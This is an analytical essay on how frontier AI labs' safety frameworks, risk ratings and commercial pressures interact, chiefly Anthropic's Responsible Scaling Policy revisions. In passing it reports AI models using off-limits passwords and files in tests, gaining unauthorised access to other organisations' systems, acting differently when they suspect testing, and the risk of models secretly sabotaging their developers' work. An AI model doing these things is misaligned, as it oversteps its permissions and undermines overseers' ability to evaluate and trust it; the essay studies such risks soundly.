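Anthropic's behaviour in May 2025 fits this prediction. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include tighter security and filters against help with biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. This was a cautious decision, since Anthropic had not shown that the risk was high. But it had also spent months preparing the protections, which made the decision easier.

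### A promise to pause and its escape clause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and by GovAI's count 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause the training or release of more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later supported parts of Coxon's warning, told a critic at the time that the conditions for a pause were very clear. thezvi quotes the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as evidence that staff presented the policy as binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

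Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, which later became broader. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The policy allowed this on the grounds that it would add little risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

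The 2024 revision also gave assessors more discretion. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic gave reasonable grounds for both changes, explaining that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the three-month schedule left teams too little time to improve their methods. But the more a rating depends on judgement, the more easily incentives can affect it.

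In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard for them to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the relevant risks. A less charitable reading is that the company adjusted the standard to what it could achieve, and thezvi complains that requirements changed "when inconvenient".

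### How the threshold for AI research changed

The most consequential threshold concerns automated AI research, the subject of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Anthropic added one in 2024 and has redefined it several times.

| Version | What a model must be able to do | What Anthropic would then do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), lower level | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Make a case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels |
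| 2.1 (March 2025), higher level | Dramatically speed up AI progress | Secure the model against state-backed thieves, as staff generally understood it, or pause |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue the goals in a public roadmap |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue safety projects and publish risk reports with external review |

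Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If AI systems normally become nine times more powerful in a year, measured by the combined effect of more computing and better methods, they would have to become 81 times more powerful in the same time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity doesn't count, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

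In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays the same with them. AI has then doubled the pace, but under version 3.4 the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend is more likely to stay steady. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

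Version 3.0 removed the lower, entry-level threshold, and later clarifications ruled out readings under which a model might have reached the remaining one. A company would make such changes if it wanted to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, but also if it kept finding that its definition covered cases it had never meant to include. The timing of the removal is awkward for Anthropic, which had decided two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold.

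### Anthropic's case against its own policy

Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that models had reached thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

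This is unusually direct testimony that a framework can push a lab's risk estimates down. A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing fact about itself. But the admission also helped Anthropic justify dropping its most demanding promise, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Someone who has felt such pressure is also poorly placed to judge whether he and his colleagues resisted it.

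Karnofsky also thinks the old policy did some good. He doubts that Anthropic would otherwise have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. This required help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the work mattered. He concludes that such rules work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable.

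A lab that faces a $2 billion delay has good reason to spend $500 million in advance on safeguards that would prevent it. But if no amount of money could produce the safeguards in time, the lab can avoid the delay only by reporting that the threshold has not been reached or by changing the rule. The pressure on the assessment is therefore greatest when the threshold's requirements are impossible to meet, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

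A second difficulty is what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, despite paying for a large randomised trial. He expects that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would persuade few people and mostly help its competitors.

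As with the Challenger launch, much depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic's old policy required the company to show that a model was safe enough. When tests can no longer show this, the company must stop even though the evidence is inconclusive, accept a weaker kind of proof, or change the rule.

GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which the company believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, but then it would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option GovAI prefers.

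### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections, but stronger measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the industry. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

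The other main addition was the risk report, due every three to six months. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and intended it to go further than system cards, which labs publish with new models to describe their abilities and test results. Risk reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. Since July, Anthropic has had to give an unredacted version to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular security clearance received one.

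Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model (one that has reached the AI research threshold) and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. In the second, all the rivals with such models can make a strong case for their own safety, and Anthropic will wait until it matches them. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay anything in the meantime.

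Declaring that a model has reached the threshold is therefore less of a burden than before, but it could still delay the model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and it makes external review compulsory if the company removes important information from the public report. To avoid the delay, Anthropic could deny either that the model has reached the threshold or that it has a clear lead. Some of the pressure on its estimate of its own model may therefore shift to its estimate of rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders can hardly check.

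GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because it worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would attract attention and perhaps lead to regulation, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release probably would not. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. It suggested further promises that would demand little of Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level.

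It became more positive after closer study, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It valued the openness about internal models and about the reasons for going ahead, and thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to make a promise the company would not keep.

Thezvi agrees that it was better to abandon the promises openly than to break them quietly later, but insists that Anthropic did break promises people had relied on. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice to itself. The pause in general releases that Amodei announced on November 30 may qualify if it lasts. Anthropic paused under a policy that no longer contained the general promise to do so, which suggests that a framework's wording is a poor guide to what a company will do.

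### When a rival lowers its standards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on their competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first do four things:

- rigorously confirm that the risk has really changed
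- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) is less specific. It sets "critical capability levels" and calls for tests that should give warning before a model reaches them. But Google DeepMind presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

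These provisions rely on marginal risk, which can fall simply because a company's rivals have become more dangerous.

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker tries all three models and needs help from only one. Strict safeguards fail 5% of the time, loose ones 30% and minimal ones 90%, and each lab's safeguards fail independently of the others'.

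| Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Chance that the attacker gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Strict | 14% |
| Minimal | Strict | Strict | 91% |
| Minimal | Loose | Strict | 93% |
| Minimal | Loose | Loose | 95% |
| Strict again | Loose | Loose | 53% |

If B loosens its safeguards while A is strict, B adds about 23 percentage points to the risk. If A already has almost no safeguards, B adds only about two points, and C can then loosen its own and add slightly less than that. B and C can both state their marginal risk accurately and call it low. But if A later becomes strict again, the risk falls only to 53%, instead of the 14% it would be if B and C had stayed strict.

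One lab would also find it hard to reverse the process alone. If all three labs have minimal safeguards, the attacker almost always succeeds, and a single lab that becomes strict lowers the chance of a successful attack by less than one percentage point. If all three became strict, they could lower it to 14%.

OpenAI's conditions would not necessarily prevent this. B's loose safeguards are still far more protective than A's, and the worse A becomes, the easier it is for B to argue that it adds no meaningful risk. Public acknowledgement may help more, because regulators and the other labs would learn that a standard has fallen. Anthropic's policy addresses the problem more directly. The company promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk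 is high, it must also describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public. Under this policy, B's report would include the 93% as well as the two points.

Counting only marginal risk lowers a lab's estimate much less when the harm comes from its own model acting against its developers. If the other labs together have a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe and one more lab has an independent 5% chance, that lab adds 4.5 percentage points to the total risk, so it can't use its rivals' risk to excuse much of its own.

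### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example of such a judgement. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research that those tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the entry-level threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

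But five of them had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest one available. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR considered it more accurate to say that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. It expected Anthropic to correct its report.

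METR also criticised the design of the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have given the most reassuring answer. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might encourage staff to understate what the model could do.

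Following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose that 30 out of 100 employees believe a model has reached a threshold and 70 do not, and that a tenth of each group misread the question. Then 34 people answer "reached", seven of them by mistake, and three people wrongly answer "not reached". If the company contacts only the 34, the seven correct themselves but the three do not, so the final count is 27. Contacting everyone would give the correct figure of 30.

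METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees. It also agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it based that conclusion largely on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

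It also objected to the reasoning because a model might greatly accelerate AI research without completely replacing any researcher, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Ruling out full automation therefore did not rule out the danger.

Thezvi reached a similar verdict on the release in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Thezvi was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to go ahead, but thought the release was correct and that every other company's system was worse. In the second part of the review, thezvi judged that the assessment process was breaking down.

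The rating of Opus 4.6 was probably right, but Anthropic's survey could easily have produced the same result for a more dangerous model. A weak process is most likely to mislead when the model is close to the threshold, which is also when a declaration would matter most.

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave the simpler reason that the model was no advance on the most capable model Anthropic already had. Comparing two models is easier than judging how close one is to a threshold. But if the earlier model's rating was too low, the new model's rating will be too low as well.

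### The rating that went up

In August 2026, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings related to sabotage from "very low" to "low". Sabotage here means that a model secretly undermines its developers' work, for instance by interfering with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The increase is evidence against the view that Anthropic's assessments can only stay the same or become more reassuring.

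Anthropic had also taken on some of this work before its policy required it. With Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, without declaring that the AI research threshold had been reached. It said it did not want to rely solely on subjective judgements about that threshold. OpenAI's announcement in September that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity also suggests that labs do not always choose the less burdensome answer.

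A company can raise its risk rating and still consistently understate the risk. Suppose that "very low" means a risk below 1%, "low" means 1% to 5%, and a company always reports half the risk that its evidence supports. If the risk rises from 0.5% to 4%, the company will report 0.25% and then 2%. Its grade will go from "very low" to "low", as an honest company's would. With grades this broad, readers can see that the company raised its estimate in response to evidence, but can't tell whether it raised it enough.

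The timing of the increase also fits two explanations. Anthropic had more capable models in August than in February, so the risk may have grown. But the February rewrite had reduced the drawbacks of giving a high rating, and Karnofsky had predicted that this would make honest reports easier. If he was right, some earlier ratings may have been too low.

In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". One reassuring result was that, in tests with deliberately weakened restrictions, the model used off-limits passwords or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, honest assessors can rate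 its risk too low even when they have no financial incentive to do so.

### How to tell an honest low rating from a distorted one

The most direct test would be to change the consequences of an answer and keep the evidence the same. A lab could give two groups of its assessors the same file on an old model. It would tell one group that the answer "reached" would have delayed the release by three months, and the other that it would only have added a page to a report. If the first group answered "not reached" more often, the difference would measure how much the prospect of a delay distorted their answers. Anthropic could do this with Opus 4.6, since it has rated models under both a strict policy and a looser one.

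A lab could also write down, before it tests a model, which results would raise the risk rating. An assessor who decides this only after seeing the results can more easily explain away a bad one. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 because the best tests change quickly and old ones may miss new dangers. It could still choose new tests for each model and record in advance how it will interpret the results.

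Surveys are easy to improve. METR recommends more participants, neutral wording, and a question that either accepts any percentage or includes an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%. The company could also ask follow-up questions of everyone, or of a random sample, instead of only the people who gave unwelcome answers. The survey results could then be compared with estimates from outside assessors who have the same evidence and nothing to gain from a launch.

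Judgements about capability also leave a track record, unlike estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Within months of a release, users often find out whether a model can do what its developer thought it could not. Unbiased assessors should overestimate a model about as often as they underestimate it, so if they made ten clear errors, the chance that all ten were underestimates would be about 1 in 1,000.

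Counting how often labs underestimate and overestimate risk needs care, because underestimates are easier to notice. When OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, the mistake became public. If a lab overestimates a model's risk and holds it back, outsiders may never learn that the model was harmless. To count both kinds of error fairly, a lab would have to keep testing the models it holds back.

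## Does the market reward the lab with the lowest risk estimate?

In November 2026 Anthropic made the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If competition between labs favoured low risk estimates, we would expect the companies whose leaders see the least danger to pull ahead instead.

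There are three possible explanations. Competition between companies may not favour low estimates at all. Warnings about the danger may help a company gain staff, customers or favourable laws. Or competition may favour the relative-safety belief, which lets a leader think the danger is high and still develop AI at full speed.

### What the heads of five labs have said

Heads of labs seldom give a probability of catastrophe, and those who do rarely give a time frame. The table has a dated statement from each company's leader at the time. The grades come from the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts rated eight companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI.

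| Company | Statement | Time horizon | Safety grade | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, September 2025: "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | None given | C+ | Worth about $1.75 trillion in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, November 2023: "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | None given | C+ | Worth less than $965 billion in May 2026 |
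| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, July 2025: the risk is "definitely non-zero" | None given | C | Part of Alphabet |
| xAI | Elon Musk, March 2024: "about 10% or 20%" that AI ends humanity | None given | D | Part of SpaceX |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, April 2024: no model due "in the next year" comes close to posing existential risks | One year | D | Earns most of its money from advertising |

The Associated Press reported what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day of trading. The limit on OpenAI's value comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It reports that a funding round in May put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI is preparing its own offering and reportedly hopes to be worth more than $1 trillion.

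These statements are hard to compare. Things could go "really, really badly" without humanity going extinct, so Amodei's figure may cover more outcomes than Musk's. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing such figures directly, because people define "doom" differently and use different time horizons. Leaders also change what they say. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which is very different from his statement in the table.

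A high stated estimate does not guarantee careful practice either. Musk's figure is close to Amodei's, but the experts gave xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

### What five companies can show

Only Amodei and Musk gave figures, and the three other statements are too vague to rank. Even a full ranking would prove little, because five companies can be ordered in only 120 ways. Suppose the rankings by risk estimate and by success differed only by a swap of two neighbours. Chance alone would produce a match at least that close, in the same or reverse order, about 8% of the time, so only a perfect match would meet the usual 5% standard for evidence.

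The five companies aren't independent cases, since Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked there. Three of them belong to larger businesses, so their share prices are a poor measure of how investors value their AI work.

The comparison also depends on which companies are in the table. Adding the chipmaker Nvidia would make low estimates look more profitable. Jensen Huang, who runs it, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and the company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years. But Nvidia sells chips to labs whether or not they worry about AI, so Huang's opinion of AI risk probably had little to do with its success.

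Changes within one company are more informative. Amodei warned about AI throughout 2026, but Anthropic's growth varied widely. Figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo 2026) imply that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz 2026), attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers care more about model quality than about the chief executive's views on extinction.

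### Why investors may ignore the risk of extinction

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong even though the company had warned investors about the risks at length. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, cover what could go wrong. Two days before the sale, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion. The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, for about $81 billion.

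In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, says he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. He cites CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update wiped out much of its market value.

This is reasonable from an investor's point of view. Suppose $100 buys either Anthropic shares that will be worth $115 in a year if there is no catastrophe, or a mix of other companies' shares that will be worth $105. A 20% chance of a catastrophe that makes everything worthless lowers the expected values to $92 and $84, so Anthropic is still the better investment, by the same ratio as before. But if the 20% chance is of an accident that ruins only Anthropic, its shares have an expected value of $92 while the mix is still worth $105, so the mix is the better investment.

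A chief executive can therefore state a high risk of extinction without losing investors, as long as investors don't expect the company to do worse than others. The share sale is good evidence that investors don't penalize a company for stating a high estimate. It is weaker evidence about whether they penalize a company for acting on one, because the company whose shares they rushed to buy had also increased its quarterly revenue twelvefold in a year.

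The pause in general releases that Amodei disclosed on November 30 is a better test because it could cost shareholders money. Four days later, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors had not abandoned the stock, but many other things can move a newly listed share in its first weeks, and investors may have expected the pause to be short.

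### Do warnings attract staff and customers?

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recounts that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so powerful that they are dangerous. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little downside, and that doing so helped set it apart from its competitors.

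The evidence that a reputation for safety helps a company is strongest in hiring. Jacob Coxon, who later resigned in protest, joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and so did some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI. This is a commercial advantage in a field with so few experts. It doesn't require anyone to be insincere, because a company whose leaders believe the danger is high will attract people who agree with them.

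There is less evidence that the warnings attract customers. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, but its models had also become much more capable. Other technology companies would presumably have copied the warnings if they increased sales, but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia mostly dismissed the risk of extinction while their companies' sales of AI products and services grew. Customers may value a related quality, such as a model that reliably follows instructions, but a company can advertise that without mentioning extinction.

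### Do warnings bring favourable laws?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. After the heads of several labs asked on December 1 for stricter rules, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that they only wanted to protect their market position and block new competitors. People on the left as well as the right have this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

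Regulation can favour large companies. Suppose that audits and reports cost every lab $200 million a year. That would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a challenger that earned $1 billion. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) partly avoids this problem by proposing to cover models able to pose catastrophic risks and to use revenue and spending thresholds to single out very large developers. Small companies would avoid the costs unless they caught up.

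The labs' past behaviour doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on them. Anthropic asked for amendments and then cautiously supported the bill, which the governor vetoed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of publicly supporting strong oversight while lobbying against any enforcement that comes before harm has occurred. If that is fair, Anthropic wanted lighter rules than its reputation suggests, which is a different aim from burdening its competitors.

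Anthropic's reputation for caution has not won it favor in Washington either. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, and that Anthropic was also fighting an export control. The dispute was about military use rather than extinction, so it is an imperfect test of how officials respond to a lab's risk estimates. But Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that officials were losing patience with AI leaders in general and saw them as a political liability.

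Regulatory capture could still happen, since a law that Anthropic sincerely thinks necessary could also protect its profits. But it doesn't explain how Anthropic got ahead, because the company overtook OpenAI before any such law existed.

### When every lab thinks it is the safest

Anthropic once described its strategy as a "calculated bet". In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have labs focused on safety at the frontier. Altman made a similar argument to Musk in 2015, writing that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Musk later fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI, and Ilya Sutskever left to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Each new company added a competitor to the race, and its founders presented it as a safer place to build powerful AI.

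If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. The fifth may be right, even if its reasons for believing so are self-serving. Based on the Future of Life Institute's grades, Anthropic has as good a claim to being the safest as any lab, though OpenAI also received a C+.

A lab can be right that it is safer than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by competing. Suppose a careful lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If both race and are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 15%. Without the careful lab, the careless one could take its time, which might reduce its risk to 12%. The careful lab would then add three percentage points to the risk by competing. If the careless lab would have rushed anyway, the careful lab reduces the risk by five points. The relative-safety belief therefore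 depends on both whether the lab takes better precautions and whether it makes its rivals hurry, and outsiders can check the precautions more easily.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Someone who thinks this has good reason to want careful people in charge, and may easily conclude that he is one of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

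The relative-safety belief affects who runs a lab. Suppose 100 people are able to lead one. Half of them put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, and all of these are willing to lead. The other half put it at 20%, and only ten of these are willing, because they think their own lab would be the safest. The 60 willing people have an average estimate of 5%, compared with 11% for the whole group. One in six of the willing people is very worried, and all of the worried ones hold the relative-safety belief.

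A single worried chief executive is therefore compatible with selection for low estimates. Two leaders out of five with double-digit estimates would be more than this example predicts, but the sample is tiny, and more than one in five worried people may trust their own lab. Someone could refute this explanation by finding several leaders who think the danger is high, consider their rivals at least as careful, and race anyway. Nobody in the table has publicly described themselves this way. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher who supported parts of Coxon's warning, said that developers continue both because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors (quoted in Nolan). If he is right, that fear explains only part of their behaviour.

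### Laws that encourage a company to state the danger

Under American securities law, investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They seldom sue a company for warning them too much. A company about to sell shares therefore has good reason to mention every serious danger.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section on risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

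But the law gives companies more reason to mention dangers than to estimate them. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It did not say who had raised them or how likely the harm is. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

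On November 2 Anthropic amended the prospectus to say, more specifically, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which is the capability threshold for AI research in its safety framework. A lab usually gains from deciding that a model has not reached a threshold, but Anthropic had a reason to disclose early that a model would probably reach this one, because shareholders could sue if it knew and kept quiet.

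State and European laws add duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic now has a framework for complying with such laws and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary addition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents.

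SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

Even a large fine has little effect if a company can argue that it had no duty to report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal a month later. LawAI thinks unclear wording in the law may be part of the reason.

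### Liability, insurers and customers

Liability rewards a company for preventing harm, regardless of what it says about the danger. New European Union rules on defective products, due to apply from December 9, 2026, cover software and do not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, would rather rely on product liability than make companies seek approval.

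This works for accidents that a company can pay for. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, far too little to pay for the $1 trillion accident in the earlier example about capability thresholds.

Insurance can extend liability, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless companies more. The insurer would also reward accurate risk estimates, whether high or low. However, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without that coverage, labs would not pay a premium that rises with the risk of catastrophe.

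Large customers can push a lab toward more caution or less. A bank that has built its systems around a model will want to know how the model could fail, and may ask for contractual protection or choose a more reliable supplier. The Department of War, by contrast, wanted fewer restrictions, so it dropped Anthropic. Customers generally care about harm to themselves, so they give a lab little reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

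### The price of waiting

The cost of delay works against these pressures. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If delaying its products by three months had postponed that growth by a quarter, it would have cost the company $5.4 billion in revenue, or 5,400 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, over roughly two decades. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet its commitments comfortably only if it keeps growing. Some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. A long pause would leave Anthropic paying for computers it had less use for, although it could use some of them for safety research.

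Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to demand speed. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. By law, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI.

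Outside investors therefore can't easily replace Amodei with someone less worried, as the board of an ordinary company could, which blocks one way selection might work. But investors can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Influence could then shift to a faster rival without anyone at Anthropic being removed.

### A request to be slowed down

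On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. It blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Musk were among those who responded favourably.

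Amodei then proposed legislation on November 30. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), it would require labs to assess their risks, accept independent audits, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said labs should have to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making.

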